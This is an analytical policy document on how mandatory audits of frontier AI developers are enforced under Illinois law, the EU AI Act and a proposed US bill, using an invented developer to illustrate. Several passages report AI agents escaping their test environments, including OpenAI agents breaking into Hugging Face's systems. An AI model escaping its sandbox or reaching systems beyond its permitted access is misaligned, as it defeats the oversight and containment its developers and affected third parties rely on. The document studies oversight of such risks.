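# Enforcing mandatory audits of frontier AI systems across jurisdictions

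## What an audit law has to settle

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its day, able to write software, answer questions in biology or law, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Frontier developers, the companies that train these models, have mostly decided for themselves how to test them and how much to publish. Governments have begun to add outside checks. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, the European Union lets a public office examine models directly, and a bill in the US Congress would license private bodies to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. How well these checks work depends on enforcement: who supervises the developer, who picks and pays the auditor, what the penalties are, and whether anyone involved has the skill to tell a sound safety practice from a poor one.

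US statutes define frontier models by the computing power used to train them, which is more precise than "most capable". Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A revenue threshold then determines which developers have heavier duties; in Illinois, it is $500 million in the preceding year. These figures come from the engrossed bill, which predates the signed law. The act addresses "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must take one of a few forms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape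 from its developer's control.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates "general-purpose AI models", those usable for many tasks. It classes the most capable as carrying "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on them. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

Much of the auditing starts from the developer's safety framework, which US statutes call a "frontier AI framework." This document contains the developer's rules for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. The rules cover which abilities would make a model dangerous, how staff test for them, what safeguards follow, and who decides on a release. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published a framework by May 2025.

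### Three checks that share a name

People use "audit" for three different jobs. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework. An adequacy assessment is a judgement on whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. In a regulator's evaluation, a public authority or experts it appoints examine the model itself.

Larkspur, an invented developer, has a framework that requires staff to test each new model for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. The test has 200 multiple-choice questions, and a score above 80 percent triggers extra safeguards. Staff test a new model in March. It scores 71 percent, a vice-president signs the form, and the model goes on sale. The compliance auditor finds the test record, the signature and the dates in order, and Larkspur passes the audit.

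An adequacy assessor reading the same file asks why Larkspur relies on multiple-choice questions when the danger is a model that coaches someone through weeks of laboratory work. Staff also tested a version that refuses many such questions, which lowers the score, even though determined users find ways around refusals. And the framework has no rule for the AI agents that Larkspur runs on its own network. The assessor therefore fails Larkspur. Neither outsider has tested the model itself. An official who tested it with the refusals switched off might find that it gives real help to an amateur, or that the assessor worried too much.

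Conversely, a rival with an excellent framework that its engineers ignore would fail the compliance audit, even though an assessor who read only the framework would rate it highly.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, distinguishes compliance from adequacy and would require checks of both. Large developers would hire a third party each year for a "compliance audit" against their own framework. Very large developers would also need an "assessment" of adequacy from an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses for this work.

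Compliance is easier to check than adequacy because the developer's own framework sets the standard. Homewood and colleagues describe how a reviewer can break a framework into separate controls and look for evidence of each. There is no similar list for adequacy. The House bill would have the IVO judge whether a developer's precautions are sufficient for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability of, for example, a model-assisted epidemic. Two competent assessors could disagree, and a developer facing a fine would point this out in court.

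That is a real argument for a law that only requires audits of compliance. But under such a law, a developer that promises less has fewer promises to break, so every audit gives Larkspur's lawyers a new reason to remove a specific commitment from its framework. The House bill would have a Commerce Department official write minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit this incentive but not remove it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as both verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against outside standards, with secure access to non-public information.

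### From duty to sanction

A legal duty changes a developer's conduct only through a series of steps, and if one fails, the later ones don't happen. First, the law has to cover the developer. If Larkspur's revenue or its model's training compute falls below the threshold, the law doesn't require an audit, however dangerous the model is.

The law also has to settle who chooses the auditor. If Larkspur chooses and pays its auditor and can switch every year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient to win the next contract. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, along with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. An auditor can lack competence as easily as independence. The candidates Homewood and colleagues consider range from the Big Four accounting firms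 to specialist evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. For anything beyond a minimal review, they suggest a Big Four firm together with an evaluator or other domain experts. This seems right, because an accountant may not notice that Larkspur's test is flawed, and an evaluator may never have traced a signature through a company's records.

An auditor without access can only read what Larkspur hands over. How much access is enough depends on the question. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured this in simulated audits, with neural networks trained to act as auditors. The experiments varied how much access the auditing network had to the tested model's internals, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the internals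 in estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups. To catch a developer that reported a false answer, access to the internals was decisive. In lie detection on four large language models, the first hidden layer of access mattered most, and extra queries and computing power helped modestly.

The other two experiments used small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a frontier developer's systems. Still, a statute that grants "access" without specifying queries and computing power could leave an auditor unable to finish the work. There are also limits to what auditors can currently establish with access. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out material deception by the company.

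An audit law also has to ensure that the findings are made public. If a developer may redact whatever it considers a trade secret, the public version could omit the most important finding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends that the developer have only a narrow right to redact, and that evaluators keep editorial control and indicate whether a redaction is material to their conclusions.

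The regulator also needs staff who understand the audit report. An agency with lawyers but no engineers will see that Larkspur ran its test and file the report without noticing the test's weakness. If an official does notice it, the agency needs the power to order a correction. Homewood and colleagues describe a range of responses a company could adopt itself, from no delay to holding back certain development or deployment steps until it complies in key areas or in every area. If nobody can require a correction or any of these responses, next year's auditor will report the same weakness.

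Finally, the law has to set a penalty. If the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is less than the cost of a delayed launch, Larkspur has a commercial reason to ignore the order.

### An investigation by invitation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The inquiry that followed, which Goyal and colleagues describe as the only external investigation, was an audit without legal authority. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

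METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms these terms and adds details that make OpenAI look better than the list alone does. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data, and eventually shared about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. The investigators believe the additional data greatly strengthened the report. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not query the main model either. According to the investigators, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

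On this account, OpenAI was forthcoming, but it decided the terms. It set the dates under study and requested one of the seven questions. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security compromise or its planned repairs. METR accepts that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

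Dependence on goodwill also had a subtler drawback. The investigators knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and they acknowledge that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. An auditor with a statutory right of entry would not have that worry. However, Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves in front of a reviewer, and the risk presumably grows when the review can end in a fine. The nine OpenAI researchers who talked with the team in some depth might have said less to a state inspector.

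The law also gave regulators no automatic access, because the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. Goyal and colleagues explain that SB 53 defines the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. Charnock and colleagues recount that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with access close to an employee's. This could repair the access link but would not change the later ones, and a company that hosts evaluators by choice can also stop.

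### Who is bound so far

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, and the yearly requirement starts in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither California's frontier law nor New York's has such a requirement, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). A bill before the New York State Legislature would have the state accredit outside verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would require audits federally, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July.

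The EU relies more on the regulator. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and Charnock and colleagues note that developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models also commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate their models. China also keeps the power with the state. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, provide for security assessments and inspections of services with significant public influence. The measures apply to services for the public, so they don't cover a model that a developer uses only in-house.

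South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must manage and report their own risks, and the science ministry can investigate suspected violations, but the act does not require a yearly outside audit. The United Kingdom does not require audits of frontier developers, and its government has no statutory power to evaluate their models. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies, and the risk toolkit that the government published in September 2026 is for AI in the public sector, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes.

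### Choices that older regimes have already tried

An audit law has to settle whether the supervisor is central or local. A central office can gather scarce experts and spare developers duplicate audits, but if it is slow or too friendly with the industry, nobody else can step in. Local supervisors can act when a neighbour does not, but they have fewer staff and their demands sometimes conflict. Some EU laws compromise by using a lead authority, the national regulator that handles a company's cases for a whole group of countries. In the United States, the answer depends on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, which Congress could use to override a state's audit duty entirely.

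Legislators must also decide who conducts the audits. Public examiners have no client to please, but the state has to compete with developers to hire and keep them. The alternative is delegated regulation, in which private bodies, or even a company's own staff, do checks that the state would otherwise do. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, partly because governments may lack the expertise, capacity and agility to do everything themselves. They also want an "auditor of auditors" to oversee these private auditors, with the authority to revoke their accreditation.

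Fines can be fixed sums or shares of revenue. A fixed fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer at the Illinois threshold of $500 million, and 0.002 percent for one that takes in $50 billion. A percentage fine rises with the company's revenue, but the authority must then defend a very large sum in court. Charging a fixed fine for each day of a violation can partly achieve the same effect. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), so a year-long violation could cost $365 million.

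## The European Union: central supervision of general-purpose models

The EU supervises general-purpose models centrally and leaves most of the products that use them to its member states. *Article 88* of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on these models, and the Commission must entrust this work to its AI Office. If Larkspur, the invented developer, sells a model in Europe, a Spanish regulator cannot open a case about the model. It can only ask the Commission to act, and only when its own tasks require it.

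The Act distinguishes between a model and an "AI system." The model is the trained network, and the system is the product around it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. National market surveillance authorities, which check the safety of goods on sale, supervise most systems.

### What the Omnibus moved to the AI Office

The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The original Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system when the same company had developed both the system and its underlying model. The amendment makes this competence exclusive and extends it to systems and models developed by different companies in the same corporate group. It also adds AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to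 Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

| What needs supervision | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A system from the model's own developer, or from a company in its group | AI Office, with exceptions |
| A system that is, or is part of, a designated very large platform or search engine | AI Office |
| Most other AI systems | National authorities |
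| Systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |

National authorities still supervise several sensitive fields even when one company makes both the model and the system: AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices; systems for critical infrastructure and for courts; and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The AI Office's competence also does not extend beyond the developer's corporate group. If a Spanish travel agency uses Larkspur's assistant, the AI Office supervises Larkspur and the Spanish authority supervises the agency.

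The European Parliament and Council justified the transfer by citing the reach of these systems and the need for coherent supervision. They also acknowledged that member states had been late in setting up governance, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This delay is modest evidence for centralising, since developers cannot get consistent answers while some national authorities are still missing.

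The Omnibus left the AI Office with stronger powers over systems than over models. In a case about a system, its officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They may also impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover for each day the company fails to comply. The Omnibus did not change the articles on models (88 to 94), which provide for information requests and access to the model but not for inspection of premises. However, officials who visit Larkspur's Dublin office about its chatbot may find papers about the model, and the new rules let them use what they collect for the purposes of the AI Act as a whole, which would seem to include supervising the model.

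### Self-evaluation in place of a yearly audit

Article 55 of the AI Act makes the "provider", the company that places a model on the market, responsible for evaluating any model that carries systemic risk. The Act does not require a yearly outside audit of frontier developers. The provider must use state-of-the-art evaluation methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. Systemic risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

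The commitment to outside evaluation comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that describes how a provider can meet these duties. Signatories agree to use outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process, or unless they searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception could apply often while good evaluators are scarce, because a developer in a hurry to launch has little reason to search hard.

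The signatory appoints the evaluator. The evaluator only tests the model, so the result is not a compliance audit of the kind Illinois will require. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to the Code, but Meta declined, according to PPC Land (2026). Meta has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

### What the Commission can demand of a provider

The Commission normally begins by requesting documents. Under Article 91 it can require a provider to produce its documentation and any further information needed to show compliance, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Larkspur would have to send its multiple-choice test on biological weapons, the model's score, and presumably some reason for setting the trigger where it did.

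If the documents don't settle whether Larkspur complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It must first consult the European AI Board, a committee of member-state representatives. RGPD's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risk at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office. An official could then test Larkspur's model with its refusals switched off. But the AI Office doesn't have to evaluate any particular model, so a developer could go years without an official testing its work.

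Article 93 sets different conditions for the different measures the Commission can request. According to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, the Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. That clause does not mention Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. To request better safeguards, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, subject only to the general condition that the measure be necessary and appropriate. As written, the most drastic measure therefore has a lower threshold than a request for better safeguards. A court would probably expect the Commission to try the milder measure first, which in practice would require an evaluation.

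The AI Office also depends on others to report problems. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels. Engineers and contractors can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain that the model's provider has broken the rules. The third, a general complaints tool, excludes the obligations on general-purpose models, so a member of the public who notices that Larkspur's model gives dangerous advice cannot use the tool to complain about a breach of those obligations.

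### Access as deep as an employee's

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on 20 July, sets out the details of an evaluation. To access a model, the Commission issues a decision that specifies the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. The decision can also set a minimum speed and throughput for the connection, which guards against the shortage of queries that limited some of Goyal and colleagues' simulated auditors.

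Access can mean the ordinary programming interface that paying customers use, but it can also include source code, the servers that host the model, and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine what the model does. Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. The regulation allows at least every level of access that the provider's employees have, which is far more than METR's researchers had at OpenAI. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

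The Commission can also require the provider to disable logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If Larkspur could read the evaluators' questions as they arrived, it could patch the model's answers to them before the testing ended, or at least use the questions to prepare its defence.

When the European Commission published a draft in March 2026, AI & Partners, a business association in the Netherlands, objected that employee-level access is an inconsistent standard because it varies from company to company. PPC Land reports that the association wanted the Commission limited to access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives", and complained that a provider could not contest the terms before having to comply. The final regulation keeps the employee clause but adds that access must be appropriate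 to the evaluation's objectives, which mostly answers the first complaint. The second still has some force, because challenging an access decision in the EU courts does not by itself suspend the duty to comply, and the regulator may already have seen the source code by the time a provider wins.

### Who may evaluate for the Commission

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with the provider under evaluation or any other provider during at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before. The expert must then declare any interests, stay independent throughout the appointment and adequately secure what the provider discloses.

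The Commission must take these factors into account, but the regulation does not say that any one of them disqualifies an expert. A strict reading would leave few candidates, because most organisations that know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that make them. If the Commission wanted to appoint METR within a year of its OpenAI inquiry, it would presumably have to decide whether the free use of OpenAI's models matters. A lenient reading would keep METR and similar organisations available, but the Commission would then be relying on evaluators who may want to work with the same developer again.

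The European Commission recruits experts through an open call and may keep a standing list from which it can pick without a new selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use an ordinary EU procurement procedure. The standing list matters most in an emergency, since a tender that takes months is too slow for a model already on sale. Larkspur may submit reasoned objections to an expert, but the Commission decides, which avoids the problem of a developer being able to choose and replace its own auditor.

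### From suspicion to a fine

Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can use its investigative powers and, in urgent cases, order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. Interim measures require both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects and a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. If a model proved dangerous even though its provider had complied with the Act, the Commission could not order interim measures and would have to rely on Article 93.

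The Commission must send a provider preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before it can fine the provider. The draft rules had proposed 14 days. The reply may run to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. Only after receiving the findings does the provider get access to the Commission's file, and then only to the documents the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance can normally read the whole file unredacted, provided they do not share it with their client. The Commission's internal documents and its correspondence with national authorities are excluded from access.

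Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently infringed the relevant provisions of the Act. The Commission can also fine a provider for failing to answer an information request, giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, ignoring a measure under Article 93, or refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Because the same maximum applies to obstruction and to the offence itself, Larkspur would gain little by refusing to hand over a damning test result.

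The European Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. An information request, an access request, an invitation to a dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five-year period. The Commission must still impose the fine within ten years, not counting time in court. It then has another five years to collect the fine. These long periods suit a field in which a flawed safety test may be discovered only when a later model causes harm, but they do not make enforcement faster.

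The public may also learn less from this procedure than it expects. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its decision, including the penalty, when it finds that a company's AI system breaks the rules. But the implementing regulation on models does not require evaluations to be published, and it obliges the Commission to protect business secrets. If an evaluation found a serious weakness in Larkspur's model, the case could end in a private agreement to repair it, and other developers whose models had the same weakness would not learn about it.

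### The first requests

The AI Office could enforce the rules on models from 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which looks like an error because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August.

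The AI Office sent one set of requests about safety, covering model security, how providers monitor models after release, and the independent external evaluations that signatories of the Code promise. It is therefore asking whether these evaluations take place, even though the Act does not require them by name. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office.

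The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which is confusing. For AI systems, the Omnibus uses "simple request" for one that a company may decline to answer, though any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, and Mondaq describes the August requests as legally binding. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said before the powers took effect that requests for information would become mandatory in August.

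The Commission has not named the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer's answers satisfied the AI Office or only prolonged the discussions.

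The Commission's tone hardened in September, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken out of test environments. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers that it was high time to "get their house in order" and added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models and says it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026). The same account, from mid-September, mentions no formal step beyond the information requests, which may or may not lead to an investigation.

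### Forty people

The best argument for central supervision is that few people can both design a test for biological misuse and defend the result in a hearing. Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety when Virkkunen answered a parliamentary question about it, a few months before the powers took effect. Split among 27 national authorities, they would come to about one and a half people each, too few to test a frontier model.

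Having a single regulator also helps the developer, because Larkspur has to build only one secure arrangement for showing its weights, and each additional arrangement would be another place from which someone could steal them. If national authorities supervised models separately, they would also have to agree on what counts as an adequate test, and they might never agree because there is so little science to settle the question.

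But forty is also a small number for the work the Act gives the AI Office. Pour Demain, a think tank, judged the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If the two figures count similar jobs, the staff would have to quadruple to meet that recommendation. The Omnibus has also given the AI Office more AI systems to supervise. It promises "adequate resources" for enforcement, but subject to the EU's budgetary procedure, so it guarantees no particular sum. The AI Office can recover enforcement costs from companies whose AI systems break the rules, but the articles on models give it no similar power.

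The Commission replies that it can borrow expertise. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has become lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission department to which the AI Office belongs, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model. This should help with testing but less with the other work, because the AI Office's own staff still have to decide which model to examine, draft the access decision, interpret the result and answer long submissions from the developer's lawyers. With 40 people, the office could probably manage a few evaluations a year, but it seems unlikely to be able to examine every leading model annually.

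### A supervisor inside a political executive

The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and promotes Europe's technology industry. Most of the leading developers are American. Help Net Security notes that the new powers could worsen relations between these companies and the Commission, which has been pushing for "tech sovereignty". The Commission might be lenient with an American developer to protect a trade deal, or treat it more harshly than a European one.

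Providers can protect themselves against harsh enforcement by reading the file, answering the findings and challenging a decision before the Court of Justice. There is little protection against a Commission that prefers not to act. A company that complained about a model's provider may give its views before the Commission closes the case, and a national authority may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model. For AI systems, the European Parliament and Council required the AI Office to tell a national authority within four months whether it will act, and to give reasons if it won't. Article 88 sets no such deadline for models.

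Political exposure has not stopped the Commission from fining large American companies. In July 2026 it imposed penalties of €890 million on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, according to etailment. A national authority in a small country that hosts a developer's European headquarters would probably not be under less pressure. A separate EU agency with its own budget might be better placed than either, but the Omnibus did not create one.

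### Where the model becomes a product

The boundary between models and systems is hardest to keep for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves over long periods. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act assumes systems have clear limits and stable risks, and that the companies involved have clearly separate roles. Agents fit none of these assumptions well. The paper also argues that agents complicate the division of authority between the AI Office and national regulators, which could delay an intervention.

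Suppose the Spanish travel agency builds its own booking agent on Larkspur's model and gives it a payment card and access to customers' e-mail. The agent starts sending passport scans to a fraudulent hotel. The AI Office may find that the model did well in every reasonable test, and the Spanish authority may find that the agency followed Larkspur's instructions. The fault lies in the combination of the model and the access the agency gave it, and neither supervisor is responsible for both. Information about the fault is also divided between Larkspur, which knows how the model behaves under manipulation, and the agency, which knows what it connected the model to.

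The Omnibus closes part of this gap. If Larkspur sells the booking agent itself, the AI Office supervises both the model and the product. Many widely used assistants come from the companies that trained their models. For agents from other companies, the two levels have to cooperate by making requests and sharing information. The European Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, though it has put out a tender for technical help that includes testing their safety and security.

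Changing the supervisor would not solve the whole problem, because the rules are also limited. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most of the Act's substantive duties on systems apply only to those classed as high-risk, and that many agents will not be in that class. The travel agency's agent probably would not be. Even for high-risk systems, the Omnibus has postponed the duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product.

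## Illinois: annual audits enforced by the state attorney general

The EU gives a public office the power to test frontier models but does not require a yearly audit. Illinois requires the audit but does not give a public office that power. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), on 6 July 2026.

The signed law, Public Act 104-0538, keeps the engrossed bill's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and counts affiliates' revenue toward the revenue threshold. It requires a safety framework and an audit only from developers above the revenue threshold, which it calls "large". Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but only large developers face penalties for failing to do so.

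Larkspur could fall under the law without an office in Chicago. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that the law covers any developer whose models people in Illinois can use. It also reports that analysts expect about 30 models above the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. There will be fewer audits than models, because the audit duty applies to each company and one company may train several such models.

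### What the auditor examines

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework and to publish a report with each new model. Section 10 also requires the developer to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses in-house, so the audit extends to models the public never sees. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them.

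The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, and the security of model weights. The act sets no minimum standard for these, so Larkspur's multiple-choice test would satisfy the auditor as long as staff used it. The audit checks only compliance, which Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a supporter who helped shape the bill, regards as the law's main limit. He said a developer could do everything in its framework and still release something risky (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He would like outsiders to judge whether a model is ready for release.

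The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and recommend improvements where applicable. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. This goes a little further than checking records, since Larkspur's auditor would have to ask whether the vice-president who signed the test form could have stopped the launch.

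The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. These rules protect real secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to show later what a document contained. The act does not mention access to the model itself. An auditor may not need it to check whether staff ran a test, but probably does if they suspect that the recorded score is false, as the simulations by Goyal and colleagues suggest.

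### Who picks the auditor

Larkspur chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest". Shares in Larkspur would clearly count, and the audit fee cannot, or nobody could do the work. It is less clear whether the term covers a firm's income from advising Larkspur on computer security, even if that income is ten times its audit fee. The report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit, so readers might learn about the advice. However, Larkspur can still replace a strict auditor after one year or keep a lenient one for twenty years.

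The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier AI safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but the act does not name any for AI safety or require a state body to write them, and nobody licenses the auditors. A column in The Korea Times (2026) argues that the law leaves open who will perform the audits.

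TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposed the audit clause for a related reason. Its representative Ninia Linero told a legislative committee in May that private actors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. TechNet is right that the standards are missing. Its complaint about subjectivity is weaker, because an auditor can establish that a test took place without judging its quality. But if a framework is vague, for example if Larkspur promises "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor has to decide what is appropriate. A public standard would deal with this problem better than dropping the audit.

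Legislators responded to some criticism with later amendments. The Daily Herald reports that the amendments clarified the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information, after Senate Republicans, Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency raised concerns. The amendments also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. The delay gives the field roughly a year and a half to build auditing expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

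The amendments did not add a sanction for bad auditors. The lead auditor must sign the report and certify its results, but the act's ban on misleading statements and its civil penalties apply only to developers. A careless auditor could lose its reputation or face a claim under other law, but officials could not use this act to bar it from the next audit.

### What the state gets to read

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still keep its redactions.

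A developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed text for five years. The act has no procedure for an official to check the justification against the removed text. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's staff skipped the biological-weapons test on one model. The developer might publish that it deviated from its framework once and redact the details for reasons of public safety. The attorney general would then know about the deviation, but not whether staff had skipped a test or only failed to get a signature.

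Officials may sometimes obtain the full report. The act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected them to have some. A developer could hand one over voluntarily, or a court could order it to do so during a lawsuit. Other Illinois law may also let the attorney general demand documents before suing, but this act does not add such a power.

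Employees can also alert the state to violations or serious dangers, including through the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, and the act protects those responsible for critical safety risks when they do. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who reports a concern monthly updates, a duty that goes beyond California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These protections were written for the developer's employees, and an outside auditor who finds something alarming may be bound by the developer's confidentiality rules.

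### After a bad finding

A developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations or delay a release until it has fixed a problem. However, it violates the law if it does not comply with its own framework, so the attorney general can start building a case from an audit report that records a deviation.

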